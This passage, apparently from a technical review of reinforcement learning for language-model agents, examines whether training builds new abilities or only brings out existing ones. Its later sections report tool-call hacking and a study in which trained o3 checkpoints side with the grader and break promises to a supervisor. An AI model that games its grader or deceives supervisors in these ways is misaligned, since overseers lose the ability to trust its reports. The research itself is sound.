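| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

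*Use of "wait", from Kou and colleagues.*

Training therefore made the model use the word more often and also made it better at reacting to errors. The improvement contradicted Kou and colleagues' preregistered prediction. It is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can improve a behaviour the model already had, as well as make it more common.

A single "wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten contained an error, then before training about 21% of these reactions would follow an error, and after training about 24% would. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, and a model that writes "wait" may not correct the mistake.

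### Learning from random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, it may not always need a useful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with five rewards. One was the usual reward for correct answers. The other four rewarded the model's most common answer, any answer in the required box, answers matching a label known to be wrong, and responses chosen at random with a probability of one half.

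| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Format only | 13.8 points |

*From a starting accuracy of 49.4%, from Shao and colleagues.*

Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. A reward may therefore work on a Qwen model because of that model's pretraining, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families.

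"Spurious Rewards" traces much of Qwen's gain to what it calls code reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

The difference in accuracy could arise because the model uses code on easier questions, so Shao and colleagues also made it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised accuracy by 15.0 points without training. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code often but badly.

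Code use can rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness, so the doubling described earlier in *TORL*, whose models also specialised in mathematics, may not reflect learning. When Shao and colleagues trained with true rewards, the share of answers that used code rose and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language, which made the fall a better sign of learning than the rise.

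#### The untrained model with better prompts

Better prompts account for much of the apparent gain from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that an irrelevant prompt of lorem ipsum placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, R1 template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
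| Untrained, template from another training run | 16.9% | Kou and colleagues |
| Untrained, Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Untrained, four worked examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Untrained, told to use Python | 64.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Untrained, placeholder text | about 69% | *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* |
| Untrained, no template | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
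| Trained on random rewards | 70.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Trained on true rewards | 78.5% | Shao and colleagues |

Training with random rewards raises the score about 2 points above the best untrained score, and training with true rewards raises it between 9 and 10 points. The standard error from 500 questions is about two points, so the gain from random rewards could be noise, but the gain from true rewards is unlikely to be. Both figures are approximate because the evaluation settings also differed.

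Other models have also started with low scores. Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on MATH-500 in a run that Gupta and Joshi cite for its tolerance of verifier errors, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for a model of the same name before training.

#### Three explanations

With random rewards, the expected advantage of every response is zero, so the updates should cancel out on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on probability changes. With a 20% limit, a random reward stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. A token that started at 0.85 never reaches the limit, because 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1. Common tokens can therefore gain more probability than rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

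In the original experiments, removing clipping in three different ways stopped the increase in code and accuracy over 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the clipping explanation more directly, calculating that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied under random rewards but provides no meaningful learning signal.

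Another explanation is that the test questions were in the pretraining data (contamination). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued that training on random rewards helps Qwen models retrieve answers they have memorised. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They gave models only part of each question and checked whether the models could complete the question and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as uncontaminated, spurious rewards brought only a marginal gain.

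They also altered specific neurons in the trained Qwen model and could raise or lower its performance on contaminated questions, which supports the idea that the model retrieves stored answers. However, they labelled a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so the model may have improved on some of these questions for other reasons, such as switching to Python.

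Results on newer questions also suggest contamination. Shao and colleagues found that random, wrong-answer and format rewards each raised scores on AIME 2024 by about 10 points, but changed scores on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The comparison is rough because each competition has so few questions.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the gains to model strength instead. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and do less damage. If each attempt has a 50% chance of a positive reward, a group of eight contains on average 0.4 rewarded wrong answers when accuracy is 90%, and 2.8 when it is 30%. The paper also reports gains in Llama and QwQ models. Its Llama results may differ from those of Shao and colleagues because it included distilled models, which are trained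 on a stronger model's answers.

#### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test answers cannot explain all the gains.

| Checkpoint | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
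| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

*After 500 steps, from Mao and colleagues.*

Random rewards can work after mid-training, but unreliably. The mean gain of 26.8 points came from only four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

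To test the explanation based on model strength, Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Both models therefore received the same number of rewarded mistakes. The later checkpoint still gained more. It improved by 4.5 points with one set of responses and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier checkpoint improved by 0.6 and 2.9. Something about the model besides the quality of its sampled answers must affect how much it gains.

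Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a certain format, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model cannot have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so it probably became better at following the instruction or at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may simply be a better way of choosing tokens.

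The starting score also poorly predicted how much a model could learn. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards. A model that scores 3.5% may have knowledge that training quickly brings out, or it may lack the knowledge.

### Counting what a model can ever solve

One way to look for hidden ability is to give the model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. If a task has a success rate of p, the chance of solving it within k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually take n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

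pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 95% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 57%. But with nine attempts per problem, the base model solves 61% of them on average, and with 128 it solves practically all of them. The trained model never solves more than 60%, however many attempts it gets. Training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

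Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better when given one attempt, but their starting models did better when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 rose over time while pass@256 fell. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models sample correct solutions more efficiently but does not give them new ways of reasoning.

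A model could solve AIME problems by lucky guessing, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. Of 25 such grade-school problems that the base model answered, 24 had at least one correctly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024, five out of six did, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming results because each program has to pass a set of tests.

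Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, and infer that these solutions were already within the base model's range of outputs. That inference depends on how probable a solution must be to count as within range. If each token in a 1,000-token solution is 1% less likely under the base model than under the trained model, the whole solution is about 23,000 times less likely. The base model can therefore assign a fairly high probability to each token of a solution that it would almost never produce in full.

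The practical value of pass@k also depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with reliable tests can generate 128 programs and keep one that works. Without such a check, a model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use, and making it more reliable is as useful as giving it a new ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would rarely produce a success to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the full problem 81% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a reliable combination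 of old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

### Agents with tools

Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment may help reinforcement learning go beyond what the base model can do. In their experiments, models answered without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents, which can use tools to get facts the model does not know and then act on them.

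Long tasks also change what pass@k measures. Suppose an untrained agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and training raises this to 98%.

| Steps in the task | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, 256 attempts | Trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 95% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 36% |

*Assuming that steps and attempts are independent and that one wrong step ruins the attempt.*

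Judging by this comparison, training would seem only to make an existing ability more reliable on the 20-step task but to create a new ability on the 50-step task, even though success on each step changes by the same amount in both. Researchers should therefore expect the base model's advantage at large k to shrink as tasks get longer, and should also measure success on individual steps.

A fair baseline gives the untrained model the same tools but should also let it answer without them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the best training method gained 28 points over the untrained model's score with code, but only 12 over its score when it answered in text.

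Testing an agent with too few attempts can also make an existing ability look new. An agent that solves a question 1% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 96% of the time, so the delayed successes of Coelho and colleagues' search agents may not reflect new abilities.

### Making the comparison fair

The starting model needs to be tested with a prompt that suits it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with published scores for the same untrained models. In most of the papers the baselines were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model. The likely causes included answers misread because of their format, unsuitable sampling temperatures and short output limits. Some of the published scores were obtained with worked examples in the prompt, which help the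 untrained model. But as Chandak and colleagues argue, training that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat a method that requires no training.

Developers should choose the prompt using questions that aren't in the test, since picking the best of many prompts on the test itself would inflate the base model's score. Yue and colleagues instead gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, which makes their success at large k more convincing.

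Both models also need the same temperature, output limit and number of attempts, and agents need the same turn limit. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can greatly change the apparent effect of training. At a temperature of 1.0, OLMo-3's use of "wait" rose about 2.5-fold after training. At 0.6 it rose 15-fold, from 5.1 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of the trained model's responses reached the length limit. Repetition probably accounts for much of the increase at 0.6.

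If the comparison is of a behaviour such as self-correction, people should check some of the labels. Kou and colleagues had experts and two language models label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after training. The experts' labels implied that the share of sentences making a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels implied a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's broadly agreed with the experts'.

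The test tasks should be newer than the model's training data, or newly generated. For a search agent, developers should also check that no web page lists the test questions with their answers. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings can show how much the model improves without any information about correctness. Developers would need several such runs, because the results of Mao and colleagues varied widely between seeds.

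## Tests that change what the agent sees

Comparing a trained agent with its starting model shows how much the agent has improved, but not which information it uses. An agent that questions a patient before choosing a diagnosis may rely on the replies, or it may decide from the opening description alone. Researchers can test this by changing the replies and checking whether the diagnosis changes, much as Kou and colleagues planted errors to test what "wait" signals.

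### Better reward without better questions

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied agents that have to ask for information. They separately measured whether the agents chose informative questions and whether they updated their beliefs correctly after the reply.

In one task, the agent works out a user's taste in films. Each film has known scores on several attributes, and the user gives each attribute a hidden weight. In each round, the agent picks two films and a few attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. The question's quality is 1 if each film scores higher than the other on at least one chosen attribute, and 0 otherwise. For example, if one film scores 8 for action and 3 for humour and the other scores 5 and 6, the user's answer shows which attribute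 matters more to them. If the second film scores 5 and 2 instead, the answer reveals nothing, because the first film is better on both attributes.

Belief updating is the change in similarity between the agent's estimated weights, w, and the user's true weights, w*:

Bₜ = cos(wₜ₊₁, w*) − cos(wₜ, w*)

In the other task, MediQ, the agent reads a short case description and a medical question with four possible answers, then questions a simulated patient. Question quality is the number of new clinical facts in the patient's reply. The agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and belief updating is the change in the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. If all four scores start at 0.5, and the correct answer rises to 0.7 and the highest-scoring wrong answer to 0.6, the lead grows by 0.1.

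Zou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on two tasks, rewarding only the final result. Reward rose on both. Belief updating improved slightly, but question quality stalled or fell.

Researchers argue that an agent's poor questions and its poor use of replies keep each other in place, a problem they call information self-locking. An agent that makes poor use of replies earns little more from a good question than from a bad one, so training hardly favours good questions. Poor questions, in turn, give the agent little evidence with which to practise updating its beliefs. To test this, the researchers kept the questions and replies fixed but let a hand-written rule or a stronger model update the beliefs. Question quality then correlated much more strongly with reward.

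Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast such an agent can improve. If I is the information its questions could supply to an ideal reasoner and C is the progress its own beliefs make, then one update with learning rate η gives, under their assumptions and apart from smaller terms,

gain in I ≤ ηαC

gain in C ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. When I and C are both small, both gains are small too. The theorem implies slow progress, but not that the agent stays stuck for ever.

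Better questions were possible in these tasks. When Zou and colleagues shifted credit within each trajectory towards informative questions and sound updates, success on one version of the film task rose from 18.3% to 80.3%, and question quality rose from 0.05 to 0.83.

Both measures are partial. A new clinical fact may have no bearing on the diagnosis, and a pair of films may repeat a trade-off the user has already settled. Zou and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 label the same behaviour using a rubric. By these labels, the agent with redirected credit again did better on all three tasks they checked, though by different margins. In the film task, question quality rose from 0.18 to 0.67.

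A similar problem appeared in a more realistic setting, where a 14-billion-parameter agent helps a simulated customer fix telecom faults. The agent can make repairs with its own tools or tell the customer what to do. Under plain PPO, the early reward gains came largely from instructing the customer, while the agent used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that required the agent's own tools remained hard.

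### Answering "Unknown" to every question

Zou and colleagues then replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown".

| Agent | Real replies | All replies "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

*Percentage of correct diagnoses, from Zou and colleagues.*

The trained agent lost about half as much as the untrained one. Zou and colleagues conclude that the replies mattered less to its decisions after training. They also report that a measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8, which they call a more "stubborn" pattern.

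The agent may instead have become better at inferring the diagnosis from the opening text. Training raised its score by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and by 19.75 points when the patient replied normally, so the whole improvement could have come from better use of the case description. That skill is useful, and it leaves fewer errors for the replies to correct. Before training, the agent failed 69.5% of cases without replies, and normal replies brought a net gain equal to 15% of those failures. After training, it failed 44.5%, and the net gain was 12% of those failures. By this measure, its use of the replies hardly changed. An agent also has good reason to keep its first judgement if that judgement is more often right.

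The altered conversation may also have confused the untrained agent. It scored 30.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, even though it had the case description. It may have treated the "Unknown" replies as evidence and abandoned a sensible first answer. The trained agent had probably seen such replies before, because the simulated patient gives them when it cannot answer, and may have learned to disregard them. Asking both agents for a diagnosis from the case description alone would test this.

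The 5.25-point difference between the two losses could also be noise. All four scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test of 400 questions. With that many questions, the difference has a standard error of about five points, or somewhat less because both agents presumably faced the same questions. The 25-point gain without replies is too large to be chance. The scores differ from the paper's main results, in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.00 before training and 50.50 after PPO, so they may come from another model or run.

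A stronger test would replace the patient's real replies with ones that point to a different diagnosis. An agent that uses the replies should then change its answer. The substituted replies would also look more like those the agent saw in training.

Researchers can also test search agents by deleting the evidence and checking whether the agent declines to answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 47% of such questions before training. After at most 100 steps of Search-R1 training, it declined between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

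The reward explains this change. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent's guess is right with probability p, answering pays when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Search-R1's reward has no such penalty, so λ is 0 and the agent should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. A lucky guess raises the reward curve as much as an answer found by searching.

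### Reasoning that would fit any task

An agent's written reasoning can also lose its connection to the task, which *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) calls template collapse. An agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, might write many versions of "I should plan carefully and move towards the goal" without mentioning anything specific to the board.

Entropy, the usual measure of variety, can miss this because variety has two sources. If X is the task and Z is the reasoning, then

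H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the part that depends on the task, and H(Z | X) is the part that varies between attempts at the same task.

Suppose there are four equally common tasks, and one agent has two texts for each, all eight different and used equally often. Its texts have 3 bits of entropy, 2 from differences between tasks and 1 from variation within each task. A second agent picks uniformly at random from the same eight texts whatever the task, so its entropy is also 3 bits, all from variation within tasks. Developers who tracked only H(Z | X), the variation within tasks, would see 1 bit for the first agent and 3 bits for the second.

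Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take the reasoning texts from a batch of tasks and use the model to calculate how probable each text is after each task's prompt. A text matches if it is more probable after its own prompt than after any other prompt in the batch.

| Reasoning text, and the question it came from | After the perfume question | After the mountain question | After the film question | Match? |
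|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find the singer behind Curious" (perfume) | −20.0 | −45.0 | −41.0 | Yes |
| "Look up the summit's height" (mountain) | −44.0 | −22.0 | −43.0 | Yes |
| "Search for the key facts and check them" (film) | −18.0 | −17.8 | −18.1 | No |

*Invented log-probabilities. Numbers closer to zero mean a more probable text.*

Two of the three texts match. With P prompts, a fully collapsed agent would match about 1/P of the time, or 1.6% with 64 prompts. A finer measure is the text's log-probability after its own prompt minus the logarithm of its average probability over all the prompts. This gives 1.10, the maximum with three prompts, for each of the first two texts and −0.14 for the third. Wang, Gui and colleagues also divide by the length of the text.

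The test could miss an agent that copies details from the prompt into its reasoning, which makes the reasoning easy to match, and then chooses an action that ignores them.

In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the matching score fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high, so the score can give an early warning. But across runs with different settings, success had a rank correlation of only +0.39 with Wang, Gui and colleagues' best measure of input dependence. Its correlation with entropy measures was between −0.11 and −0.14, so developers who took high entropy as a good sign would have been slightly misled.

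Matching score and success rate are only loosely related across individual runs. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the run with the highest success rate, 45%, had a matching score of 36%, while the run with the highest matching score, 91%, succeeded only 16% of the time.

Wang, Gui and colleagues plot eight runs across seven environments, and reasoning became shorter in all of them. They interpret this as a sign of template collapse. However, reasoning also became shorter in a Sokoban run that used their remedy for collapse, and Search-R1's responses shortened at first while its reward rose. Shorter reasoning alone is therefore weak evidence of collapse.

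#### When rewards barely differ

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The advantages are then small, and so is the part of the update that comes from the task. They show that its size is at most

C √Var(R | x)

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for task x and C is a constant. Groups with identical outcomes are the extreme case. Two other parts of the training objective do not shrink in this way: a penalty for departing from the original model and a bonus for entropy. On low-variance tasks these dominate the update, and they apply in the same way whatever the task.

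The measured updates fit this account, since the part that came from the task grew with reward variance while the other part stayed flat. The account is less convincing about the penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the original model. That model's reasoning presumably did depend on the task, so the entropy bonus seems a more likely cause of templates.

In a more direct experiment, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted Sokoban tasks by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter.

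| Reward variance of the training tasks | Success rate | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 |

*From Wang, Gui and colleagues.*

This is good evidence that low reward variance harms both success and input dependence. It does not establish that the loss of input dependence lowers success, because the model also learns less about solving the puzzle from low-variance tasks. In another experiment, training only on the best and worst attempts at each task raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

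The proposed remedy is to train mainly on tasks with high reward variance. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the peak success rate by an average of 6.9 points across four tasks. The gain disappeared when moves in one game had highly random outcomes, because reward variance then mostly reflected luck.

### Tool results that make no difference

A search agent can issue sensible queries and still answer from memory. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it tool-call hacking when an agent earns high reward although its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes using a search to confirm a guess from letting its results change the next step.

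Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher, a web agent built by Zheng and colleagues, with a larger set of tools. After retraining, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of tool-call hacking. But these shares, like the tool-call counts discussed earlier, do not show whether the agent used the results. The short extracts returned by a search may often have been enough without opening the page.

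A more direct test replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to the next check. An agent trained with Ma and colleagues' own method marked the response as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. Ma and colleagues report that this difference was consistent, but they print only one example and give no rate. Search engines also don't return a single meaningless word, so an agent that fails this test might still notice when ordinary results are irrelevant.

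Ma and colleagues also offered the agents a tool that was useless for the task.

| Agent | BioASQ | BioASQ with useless tool | PQArefEval | PQArefEval with useless tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 38.9 | 31.8 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| *Proof-of-Use* | 45.6 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 48.3 |

*Scores on two sets of biomedical questions, from Ma and colleagues.*

Their own agent coped better with the distraction. However, DeepResearcher's loss is poor evidence of tool-call hacking, because an agent that never used its results would lose little by calling the wrong tool. The seven-point drop suggests that DeepResearcher needed the results it missed, at least on some questions.

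*Proof-of-Use* includes a test of this kind in the training reward. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the response was helpful and cite the passages it used. If the agent answers "yes", the software replaces those passages with unrelated text and recalculates the probability of "yes". The agent earns a reward of 0.6 if that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If the agent answers "no", the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent if "yes" becomes more likely.

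This reward scores the agent's verdict on the evidence, but an agent could learn to give sensible verdicts while still answering from memory. Ma and colleagues partly address this with a separate reward for answers that the cited passages support. But the passages may support a correct answer that came from memory. A more direct test would be to swap the passages and check whether the final answer changes.

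### Conflicting beliefs about the grader

An agent can make full use of its evidence and still have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. It may do whatever it believes the grader (the process that scores its output) will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Ordinary reward curves cannot show whether a model is seeking reward. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers choose the same actions and earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Training on more tasks of the same kind gives no reason to favour one over the other.

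To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy read documents with these preferences reversed. They then compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks:

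Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

R₁ is the rate when the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are reversed. If the rates are 80% and 40%, Δ is 1.79. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference rather than the users'.

The two preferences must conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

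Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. Of the four evaluations the researchers examine most closely, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

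In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
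|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

*Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, from Højmark and colleagues.*

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. A reward curve can't show this dependence because it has only one point for that checkpoint.

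Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. After fine-tuning on either set, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method extensively, so if a model showed no gap, the documents might simply have failed to change its beliefs.

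Two checks give some confidence in the method. When the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, the method usually identified that authority. In a 120-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they may not hold for long agentic work. The other tests used agents that interact over many turns, but most of those agents had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A larger model might make better use of a patient's replies, or it might need them less because it can infer more from the opening description.
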